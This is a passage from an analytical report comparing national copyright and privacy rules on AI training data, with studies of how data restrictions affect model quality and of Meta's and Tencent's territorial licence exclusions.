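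If it does apply, much depends on how an owner opts out. For online content, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate method but names no technical standard. The usual method is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Only the owner of a site can edit its robots.txt, so this works for a newspaper with its own site but is much less useful to a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites.

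A German case tested whether copyright holders can reserve their rights in ordinary prose. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 for a dataset of images and captions. The picture agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, but suggested that prose might count as machine-readable now that software can understand it. An appeals court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, and found no proof that software in 2021 could have interpreted the terms.

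Under that reasoning, a dataset that was lawful to collect in 2021 might be unlawful to collect again in 2026, because language models can now read terms of use easily. A cautious developer would have to run a model over the terms of every site it crawls, or drop all sites with unclear terms.

A developer who respects every opt-out may still be liable if the model can reproduce works from its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, because the models could reproduce the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover those copies. An Advocate General has delivered an opinion in Like Company v Google, the first case on chatbots and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice.

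### Japan and Singapore

Japan's exception is among the most permissive anywhere. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work in any way, commercially or not, so long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. This covers copying a novel so that a program can count which words follow which, but not copying it for someone to read. There is no opt-out, so an owner can't exclude a work simply by writing "no AI training" on a website.

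The article excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, which would destroy the market for that database. Under the guidance, a developer also has a purpose of enjoyment if they train a model to reproduce the expression in particular works. Fine-tuning on one illustrator's pictures could therefore be unlawful even if pretraining on billions of web pages was lawful.

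The agency discourages knowingly collecting from pirate sites but does not say that developers who do so always lose the article's protection. Stober and Dornis note that lawyers still dispute the article's scope. Japanese newspapers, including the Yomiuri Shimbun, have sued the AI search company Perplexity, but mainly over news stories it retrieves to answer questions.

Singapore's exception is stricter about pirated material, but copyright owners have less power to override it. Section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", and the Act gives training a computer program on images as an example. Companies may use the exception, and contracts can't override it. But users must have lawful access to the material, so they can't bypass a paywall. They also can't use a copy from a flagrantly infringing site if they knew or should have known that it was one,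 which seems to rule out shadow libraries. Developers may share the copies only to let others check the results or to collaborate on research, which makes it hard to publish a training set.

### China's closed list and flexible courts

China's Copyright Law, whose latest amendments took effect in June 2021, contains no exception for text and data mining. Article 24 lists twelve permitted uses, such as private study and news reporting, and allows others only if another law or regulation provides for them. Its research exception allows a small number of copies for researchers and teachers, so it is unlikely to cover a company copying trillions of words. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also require developers to respect intellectual property in their training data.

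Chinese courts have some room to be more generous. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court told judges that, where technical innovation really required it, they could find a use reasonable after considering factors much like the four in American fair use law. A developer could ask a court to treat training this way, but would have no statutory right to it.

The best-known Chinese AI decisions involve Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found a company liable because its service generated pictures of the character, and awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model, which was supplied by someone else.

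Later that year a court in Hangzhou held a platform responsible for helping users infringe copyright by letting them upload small add-on models trained to draw Ultraman, and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan. But the court suggested that copying works for training could be reasonable if nobody showed that the aim was to reproduce the original expression or that the copying unreasonably harmed the copyright owner.

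The two decisions suggest that Chinese judges prefer to restrict a model's output rather than its training, which is close to the US Department of Justice's position. Neither decision settles whether a company like Alibaba may copy books to pretrain a model.

Chinese developers can still face suits at home. The streaming company iQiyi sued the open-weight model developer MiniMax in Shanghai over training on iQiyi's material. It reportedly asked for about 100,000 yuan, which is too little to change what any large company trains on.

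### Britain, India, Australia and South Korea

British law allows computational analysis of works that a person can lawfully access, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Musicians and writers campaigned against the proposal, and in March 2026 the government said it was no longer the preferred option. A company that trains in the UK on unlicensed books therefore has no exception to rely on.

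India may instead adopt a mandatory licence for AI training. Its current statute permits "fair dealing" for listed purposes, which courts interpret narrowly, and the news agency ANI has sued OpenAI in Delhi. In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse, but developers would pay royalties through a central body once they earned money from their models. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, objected and asked for an exception with an opt-out.

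If royalties under the Indian plan depend on revenue, a developer that gives its model's weights away and earns little would owe little, even if other businesses made a lot of money from the model. The committee would have to decide whether those businesses should pay too.

Australia has no flexible exception either, and in October 2025 its attorney-general ruled out a new exception for text and data mining. Harfield reports growing opposition in November 2026 to an AI copyright proposal there.

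South Korean law is closer to US law. Its Copyright Act has a general fair-use clause with similar factors, but judges have had little chance to apply it to AI. The country's three main broadcasters sued the internet company Naver in January 2025 over its use of their news for training. Legislators have proposed a data-mining exception, though Stober and Dornis point out that it might not cover all generative training. In late 2025 a presidential committee on AI suggested letting developers use works first and pay for them later, but creators' groups objected.

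### What developers took from shadow libraries

Developers in countries with different laws have used the same pirated books. Most of the American evidence comes from lawsuits, in which judges can force companies to hand over documents. Meta took books from LibGen, a shadow library, and from Anna's Archive, a site that combines several such libraries. One Meta engineer directly downloaded about 7 million LibGen files in 2023, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026). Meta's witness testified that the company had no policy on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, until 2025 and no record of who approved the use of LibGen.

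In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent shadow-library collections, and to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of this data that it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

Meta won in Kadrey but could still be liable over these downloads. BitTorrent users normally upload pieces of a file to others while they download it, so the authors accuse Meta of distributing their books as well as copying them. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta says any uploading was part of a fair use and that torrents were the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk.

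The clearest Chinese evidence is a paper DeepSeek published in March 2024 on DeepSeek-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. DeepSeek taught the model to read scanned pages using 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books, and named Anna's Archive as the source. The paper shows that a leading Chinese lab had more than a million pirated books and was willing to disclose this, but it doesn't establish that DeepSeek's later language models were trained on them.

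Meta had once been just as open. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama, it listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Authors sued Meta that July, and its Llama 2 paper, published the same month, named no book collection. The timing suggests that fear of lawsuits changed what Meta was willing to disclose. That fear didn't stop Meta from using pirated books, since it was downloading LibGen the same year. Chinese labs, including Moonshot, have also become more secretive, though not necessarily because they fear lawsuits.

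In January 2025 Anna's Archive wrote that it had given fast access to about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, and that most American companies backed out once they realised the collection was illegal. If true, this is direct evidence that fear of the law affects what developers collect. But Anna's Archive was campaigning for weaker copyright and had reason to exaggerate China's advantage. American companies could also download the same books by torrent without accepting the offer, as Meta did.

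### Is the Chinese regime freer?

As written, Chinese copyright law is less favourable to developers than American law. An American company can argue fair use, a defence that has already succeeded in two major cases on training, while a Chinese company would need a court to interpret a closed list of exceptions broadly. Japanese law is more permissive than either, yet Japan has produced no rival to China's Qwen. Singapore also has a broad exception, but its state-backed programme, AI Singapore, built a 2025 version of its SEA-LION model on Qwen.

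China appears to enforce copyright less heavily against developers, mainly because each case covers fewer works. The Guangzhou court's award of about $1,400 for one character is of the same order as the $3,000 that Anthropic pays for each book. Anthropic owes $1.5 billion because American procedure let three authors sue on behalf of the owners of 482,000 books. Chinese copyright owners have no equally effective way to sue as a group, so a Chinese developer can expect separate small claims.

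The Department of Justice told Judge Stein that compulsory paid licensing would put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Such a disadvantage may emerge in future, but it can't explain much of why Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads by mid-2025. By then, Anthropic and Meta had taken millions of pirated books, and no US court had yet made a developer of generative AI pay for doing so. For books, at least, the law had not kept the largest American developers from using the same material as their Chinese competitors. The law may have mattered more to smaller developers, or to European ones who took opt-outs seriously.

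| Country | Rule for commercial training | Can owners opt out? | Enforcement | Major open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use, case by case | No formal system | Many suits; $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement; OpenAI decision pending | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia |
| European Union | Article 4 exception, with lawful access | Yes, but the required form is disputed | Rulings in Hamburg and Munich | Mistral |
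| Japan | Broad exception, unless the purpose is enjoyment or the harm is unreasonable | No | Newspapers' suits against Perplexity | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks |
| Singapore | Broad exception, with lawful access and no knowing use of flagrant pirate sites | No | No prominent AI case | AI Singapore |
| China | No mining exception; courts have some flexibility | No formal system | Small awards, mostly over outputs | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax |
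| United Kingdom | No commercial exception | Not needed: permission required | Government still considering reform | Stability AI |
| India | Unclear; committee proposes a mandatory paid licence | Not under the proposal | ANI's suit against OpenAI | Sarvam AI |
| Australia | No mining exception | Not needed: permission required | Reform still in dispute | None widely used |
| South Korea | General fair-use clause, little tested on AI | No formal system | Broadcasters' suit against Naver | LG, Upstage, Naver |

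## What data restrictions cost in model quality

Copyright law can lead developers to choose one country's models for their quality only if training on the restricted text makes models measurably better. Experiments suggest that the loss in quality depends on how much text a rule removes. Excluding websites that have opted out of AI training reduces general ability only slightly. Training only on openly licensed and public-domain text reduces it more, probably much more for the largest models, because so little of that text exists.

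No developer appears to have published a comparison of two leading models that differ only in whether they were trained on the disputed text. Researchers have instead trained small models or compared finished models that differ in many ways.

### Removing websites that opted out

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from a collection of educational web pages. They trained one model on the full collection. For another, they removed all pages from sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, even pages collected years before the block. This removed 8% of the tokens.

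The model without those sites averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model with them averaged 42.5%. The team then trained a third model that also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the text. This model averaged 42.6%.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The smaller dataset's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test with two choices per question, where its model scored 57.5% against 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the model trained on the full collection leads by an average of 0.3 points. Both models also did little better than guessing on several tests, so those tests can't show what the missing pages would have added. They scored 32.0% on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, and about 20% on a common-sense test with five.

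Still, there is good reason to expect a small effect, because other websites republish much of what the blocked ones contain. The share of documents that had a 50-word sequence in common with pages from the New York Times site was 0.354% in the full collection and 0.267% after the deletions.

Medicine was the clearest exception. The team took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on a biomedical test from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. Part of this could be noise, since including mathematics and science sites also raised the second score by 1.1 points. In a much shorter training run, including the medical sites had made almost no difference. The loss in quality from excluding them may therefore be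 larger for leading models, which train for far longer than either run.

Larger models may also lose more, because they memorize more of their training data. On questions about New York Times articles, Fan and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 24.4% and one with 7 billion scored 36.4%. But a larger model might also learn the same facts more easily from someone else's summary. The team leaves open how the loss changes with model size.

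### What pirated books added

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested commercial models instead of training their own. They assembled 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, the collection of pirated books that Meta used to train the first Llama. They took about 100 short passages from each book, hid a name in each passage, and asked the models to fill it in.

A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading, because pirates may prefer popular books, which people also discuss elsewhere. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication. Books3 has many books from the early 2010s and few from after 2018, for reasons that probably have little to do with the books themselves. The estimate works roughly like this:

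effect of inclusion = difference in accuracy between years ÷ difference in Books3 coverage between years

Suppose Books3 contains 60% of the sampled books from one year and 20% from another, and a model is 1 percentage point more accurate on the first year's books. The estimated effect of including a book is then 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 points.

The estimated gains were 2.8 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 for GPT-4o. These are large in relative terms (23% and 21%) because the two models got only 11% to 12% of the names right on average. The relative gains were 7% to 9% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed no effect. The effect was larger for obscure books, which have fewer reviews and summaries online.

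Lower accuracy on recent books may not be due only to their absence from Books3, because a book published in 2022 had little time to attract online discussion before the models' training ended. Most of the effect remained after Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for each book's ratings and reviews.

The estimates could also be too low. The researchers needed the full text of every book to write the questions, and they got it from LibGen, so a developer that trained on LibGen could have used books from both groups. That might help explain why Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama did better than the GPT models overall but gained less from Books3.

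The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the test measures memorisation and gives almost no information about general performance. He is right that a model that can name the character who climbed a tree in a novel isn't necessarily better at translating or summarising. Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that their measure is narrow. Their result is stronger evidence that large models memorise individual books than that training on those books makes the models more useful.

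### Books and newspapers in Norwegian

The National Library of Norway could run a more direct experiment, because rightholders let it train on protected books and newspapers. The culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 17 models that the library and two universities trained, each with 7 billion parameters.

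The main comparison was between two models trained on different datasets. The first dataset had 40 billion words of web text, open publications and other material outside publishers' control. The second added the protected works, for a total of 82 billion words. Both models trained on about 256 billion tokens, so the first repeated its data about three times and the second about twice. On 28 Norwegian tasks, the model trained with the protected works did 6.73% better on average.

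Only part of that gain comes from the books and newspapers, which supplied 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words. Much of the rest was foreign-language text that the team added to keep the balance of languages constant.

The team also continued training the first model on particular kinds of protected text. Newspapers improved it by 6.37% and non-fiction books by 3.22%, while fiction made it 1.40% worse but its writing more varied. Some of the gains may come from the extra training itself, since the comparison model had none, though the fiction result shows that extra training alone does not guarantee a gain.

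Newspapers were among the most valuable sources in Norwegian, although they seemed almost worthless in Fan and colleagues' English experiment. The likely reason is that Norwegian has far less text to replace them with, whereas a developer who loses an English newspaper can usually find another account of the same event. A strict copyright rule may therefore reduce model quality only slightly in English but considerably in a small language.

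The benefit nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing open-weight model, instead of from random weights. De la Rosa and colleagues say Mistral's model may already have learned from so much text that more made little difference, or its training data may have included similar protected material. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because Mistral has not disclosed the data.

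Under either explanation, a developer who can't lawfully use Norwegian newspapers can make up for much of the loss by starting from someone else's model. Restrictive law at home may therefore encourage developers to adopt a foreign base model, even if the law in that model's country is no more permissive. The protected text also mattered less after the team fine-tuned its models on nearly 5,000 examples of instructions and answers.

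### Models built only on openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set a much stricter condition in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, using only text that was in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. The sources include research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, Wikipedia and computer code.

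To isolate the effect of the data, the team trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from several datasets. The model trained on a cleaned version of the Common Pile averaged 40.8% across the tests, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7%. Most of the gap came from tests of common sense. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a situation, the Common Pile model scored 39.9% and the FineWeb model 48.2%. People rarely put open licences on blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies or sport, and training on such text seems to help with HellaSwag. On MMLU, which is closer to a school exam, the Common Pile model scored slightly higher.

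Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, both called Comma and with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They describe both as comparable to models trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. The last column below shows the average score on nine tests, excluding the two programming tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Average without programming |
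|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, shorter training | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| Comma, longer training | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma's advantage over the Llama models comes from programming tests. Developers have published a great deal of code under open licences, so a model limited to openly licensed data still has plenty of code to learn from. On the remaining tests, Comma is 1 to 1.5 points behind Llama. The data restriction may reduce quality by more than this gap, because the models Comma is compared with date from 2023 and early 2024, and the Comma team could use newer training methods.

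The difference between Comma and Qwen3 is far bigger, but the two also differ enormously in computing power. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the longer Comma run this gives about 8.4 × 10²². For Qwen3 8B it gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴, or 20 times as much. Nobody can attribute the 14 points between them to the licensing of the data.

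But a shortage of data limits how much computing power a developer can usefully use in training. The Common Pile shrank to 1.84 terabytes after cleaning, or roughly 460 billion tokens. The longer Comma run repeated some sources 16 times, and each pass probably taught the model less than the one before. To train on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, a developer would have to go through the whole collection nearly 80 times.

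Machine-written text could fill some of the gap. Kandpal and colleagues excluded it from their collection because nobody has settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence. The supply of open text is also growing, and about half of their collection has been created since 2020. For now, though, a developer limited to openly licensed text could not match the leading models' training runs without buying licences or generating text. A rule requiring permission could impose a similar limit on developers who cannot pay for a large collection.

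### Apertus and retroactive opt-outs

An opt-out rule leaves much more text available for training, as the Swiss Apertus models released in September 2025 show. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Meta used about as many tokens for its Llama 3 models, which include the same two sizes. Respecting opt-outs evidently did not prevent Apertus from being trained on that scale.

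The team ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large web collections, one English and one multilingual. It then checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the top million sites in each. If a site blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted all its pages from data going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual tokens. The team kept sites whose robots.txt files it could not retrieve, so owners of closed websites could not opt out this way.

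The developers also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and removed the documents that looked most toxic in nine languages. They used a training method called Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens when it corrects the model's predictions, so the model doesn't learn every word of a passage in sequence and has trouble reciting it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of texts repeated 128 times in training. The method would help a developer avoid the kind of liability that the Munich court found when OpenAI's models reproduced song lyrics.

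The Apertus team reports that Apertus was the strongest open-data model of its size on multilingual tests and beat some open-weight rivals whose developers disclose less. These results show that a developer can respect opt-outs and still build a competitive model. They don't measure how much respecting opt-outs reduced the model's quality, because the team did not train a second version with the deleted pages included.

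Choices other than the data restrictions also affected Apertus's quality. The team suspects it set the 70-billion-parameter model's learning rate too low, so the model had not finished learning from its later data. A developer who finds Apertus weaker than a Qwen model might blame the copyright limits on its training data when the cause was a training setting or the post-training.

Neither Apertus nor Comma has become a widely used base model. They are not among the leaders in counts of downloads or derivatives, and European models together had only a small share of new derivatives five months after Apertus was released. Legally cautious training data has evidently not been enough to attract many developers, although Apertus also had to compete with newer models and with Qwen, which comes in far more sizes.

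### How much of the web has opted out

The experiments by Fan and colleagues and by the Apertus team measure how much quality models lose when developers respect the opt-outs that existed in January 2025. The loss could grow if many more owners opt out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) measured opt-outs in October 2026 on 3.4 million websites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German addresses.

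Lawenda's crawler collected each site's robots.txt file, home page and several other files in which owners can reserve their rights. A site counted as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from all its pages, used a standard signal to refuse AI training, or stated its refusal in words in one of those files. The share of sites opting out ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones.

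Those figures are shares of websites, and the sites that opt out tend to be popular and contain a lot of text. The figures can therefore be lower than the 8% of English text that Fan and colleagues removed without contradicting it. Of the German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out. In an earlier audit that Lawenda cites, researchers found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that contributed most text to three training datasets, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

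The source of the address list also affects the measured opt-out rate. Lawenda took the addresses from Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web supply much of the text for AI training. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler are usually missing from its records. To estimate how many were missing, Lawenda drew a random sample of 10,000 addresses from the official Slovak registry. In that sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, which means the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

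Many site owners did not choose to opt out of AI training themselves. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, writes its customers' robots.txt files and apparently added a refusal of AI training in August or September 2026. About 60% of its Czech and Slovak shops now carry the refusal, and they account for 78% of all Czech opt-outs on the list and 70% of Slovak ones. Where a hosting company leaves the setting off by default, at most 2.1% of sites use it. One company's decision can therefore withdraw thousands of sites at once. But losing online shops probably does little harm to a model, so a jump in opt-outs need not mean a similar loss of quality.

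It is unsettled whether a hosting company's default counts as a copyright owner's own decision. Opt-outs written into terms of use, which were at issue in the Hamburg case, are rare. Lawenda estimates they appear on fewer than 0.1% of reachable sites in each country. A developer who honoured them all would lose very little text.

### Why outsiders can seldom check

Nobody outside Alibaba or Moonshot can repeat these experiments on Qwen or Kimi, because the companies do not publish the training data. Disclosure has fallen well beyond those two companies. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. They hired people to examine 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads on Hugging Face.

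Disclosure fell partly because people began downloading different kinds of models. Before late 2022, about three-quarters of downloads went to small models that analyse text without writing it, and their developers usually named the data. People have since moved to chat models and image generators, whose developers often disclose less. The average would have fallen even if no company had changed its policy, so the fall does not mean that half of all developers stopped disclosing their data.

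Some developers did change, however, and fear of lawsuits is one likely reason, as it is for Meta's silence about its book collections. Publishing a dataset is also legally riskier than training on it, because it gives copies to other people. A ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily cover distributing those copies. Kandpal and colleagues note that copyright complaints led to the removal of the Pile, an earlier public dataset that contained Books3.

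The Norwegian project had rightholders' cooperation, but after the team shared its results, some rightholders demanded a new interpretation of their agreements, and the library could not release the models it had planned to publish. It trained replacements without about a billion words of newspaper text. The objections delayed the project, but the replacements performed about as well as the original models.

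Trade secrecy is the other likely reason developers disclose so little about their training data. The data is valuable enough that Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to its posts, and a developer who has found a good mixture of sources gains nothing by showing it to competitors. Trade secrecy also explains some omissions that fear of lawsuits does not, since a company worried only about copyright could still publish the proportions of code, mathematics and web text in its data, or describe how it filters pages. Many developers of open-weight models reveal little beyond the number of tokens.

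Chinese developers face much smaller copyright claims at home, so if lawsuits were the main reason for secrecy, they should disclose more than American companies do. DeepSeek did name Anna's Archive in 2024, but Moonshot lists no sources for Kimi K2.5. Trade secrecy therefore seems to better explain why developers generally disclose so little, and litigation why American companies in particular don't disclose their use of books. The comparison is imperfect, because a Chinese company that sells its models abroad may also worry about being sued there.

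## Privacy law and models withheld from a territory

A country's laws can affect a model's adoption there even if they don't change its quality, because a developer worried about those laws can refuse to license the model in that country. From 2024, Meta refused to license its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to developers in the EU. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the licences for several of its models.

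Privacy law was at least part of Meta's reason for withholding models from some territories. Alibaba and DeepSeek offered models in the same territories without such limits, but there is no good evidence that Meta's exclusions moved many developers to Chinese base models.

### Legitimate interest and the right to object

AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", one of the six legal grounds for processing personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because they can't realistically get consent from everyone whose name appears on the web. To use this ground, a company must have a lawful aim, such as building a useful model, and must need the data to achieve it. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that aim.

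People can object to processing on this ground, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The timing of an objection matters for a language model because a company can leave someone's posts out of the next training set, but it can't easily remove what a finished model has already learned from them.

Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, which had revenue of about $164 billion in 2024, that would be roughly $6.6 billion. The law also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there.

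### How Meta withheld its models and came back

In May 2024 Meta told its European users that it would soon train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. It cited legitimate interests as its legal basis and let users object through a form. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed consent. In June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company because its European headquarters are in Dublin.

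A month later, Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, but not in the EU, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024). Meta did not name a particular law in that statement, but *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, citing Axios, attributes the decision to fear of penalties under privacy law. Meta still offered Europeans the text-only Llama 3.1.

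The privacy explanation fits what Meta disclosed about its training data. Meta said in its Llama 3 documentation that the data included no Meta user data, but its Llama 4 documentation lists public Facebook and Instagram posts.

Privacy law only partly explains where Meta withheld its models. Britain kept nearly the same privacy law after leaving the EU, and the GDPR itself applies in Norway, yet Meta excluded neither country. In September 2024, the month it released the first restricted models, Meta announced that it would go ahead with training on British users' posts. Meta therefore seems to have worried more about how EU regulators would act than about the text of the GDPR, though other EU rules, including the AI Act, may also have concerned it.

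The first restricted models were the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reproduces the restriction and a Hugging Face notice that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". Developers in the EU could still use the text-only versions. The same restriction covered both Llama 4 models released in April 2025, because both were multimodal. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* calls the restriction new, although it already applied to the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2.

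Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) denies the licence to individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products that contain the models are exempt. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company may have engineers in its Berlin office adapt Llama 4 and may sell the resulting product across Europe, but a Berlin start-up may not do the same. Someone who lives in the EU and works for a company based outside it may use the model at work but not for personal projects.

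The restriction therefore mainly affected people choosing a base model, and consumers lost little. A European developer probably could not have avoided it by starting from someone else's derivative, because Meta requires anyone who distributes a Llama-based model to include the Llama licence.

The restriction makes little sense as a way to protect Europeans' privacy. If Llama 4 can reveal personal information about someone in France, it can also do so in an American company's product. The restriction does reduce Meta's direct dealings with European developers. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, a developer in the EU would have had a contract with Meta's Irish subsidiary.

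Nine days after releasing Llama 4, Meta announced it would resume its plan to train on Europeans' posts. It had made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, and the Irish regulator did not stop it. A German consumer association then asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to block the training.

The court refused on 23 May 2025. It took the preliminary view that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder approach would achieve its aim as effectively, and that this interest outweighed that of users, who could object or make their posts private. Meta started training four days later. Because this was a preliminary decision by one German court, it did not settle the question for the whole EU.

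Meta has since offered multimodal models in Europe again. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark, a closed model trained partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) dates its publication to 8 April 2026. In August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller multimodal model distilled from Muse, under Apache 2.0. That licence has no territorial limits.

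Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed in October and mentions "limited commercial terms" but no excluded territory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that Nebius, a Dutch firm, is one of the companies serving the model.

This is close to the strongest possible evidence that law affects where developers release weights. Meta withheld models during a dispute with regulators and released new ones after it had eased. But more than a year passed between the Cologne decision and Muse Glimmer, and Meta never lifted the restriction on Llama 4.

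Meta also had a commercial reason to return. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Meta dropped both the territorial and the commercial restrictions in Llama's terms for that model, which suggests it was loosening its terms generally.

### Tencent's three excluded territories

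In September 2025 Tencent released an image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0, under a licence that "DOES NOT APPLY IN THE EUROPEAN UNION, UNITED KINGDOM AND SOUTH KOREA" (Tencent, 2025). Tencent had used the same words in its licences for a video generator in December 2024 and for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a 3D object generator, in January 2025. It also released a language model, Hunyuan-7B, under a Hunyuan community licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan*.

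Tencent's exclusion is stricter than Meta's because it depends on where people use the model. An American company with an office in Paris could use Llama 4 there but not HunyuanImage. The restriction also covers the model's output. In the forum post *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, who lives in the EU, asks whether they could put videos made with Tencent's model on YouTube or should "completely keep my hands away". The post shows how an exclusion could discourage people from using a model without any lawsuit, though one user's worry doesn't establish how many people avoided it.

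The exclusion comes with no stated reason, and no single law clearly explains the list of places. All three excluded places have strong privacy laws and active regulators, but so does Japan, which Tencent did not exclude. Copyright law could explain why Japan is not on the list, since Japanese law is very permissive about training. But it can't easily explain why Tencent did not exclude the United States, where copyright owners have won by far the largest payments.

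Tencent's licences also count against the idea that Chinese developers release models freely because Chinese law is looser. Alibaba released most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences are permissive and exclude no countries. All three companies are Chinese and face the same law abroad, so the difference must come from the companies themselves. Tencent's large foreign business, which regulators could fine, could explain why its licences differ from DeepSeek's, but not why they differ from Alibaba's, since Alibaba also has a large foreign business.

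### Building on a model that someone else trained unlawfully

A European developer who chooses a model with no territorial exclusion may still inherit a privacy problem. In September 2024, while Meta's training plan was on hold, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for guidance. The Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, replied that December with Opinion 28/2024.

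Much depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. Its weights are numbers, but a model can sometimes repeat a person's address or medical history from its training text. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, whether by attacking the weights or through ordinary prompts, is insignificant. Regulators must consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use. Developers of open-weight models may find this standard harder to meet, since anyone can examine the weights for as long as they like.

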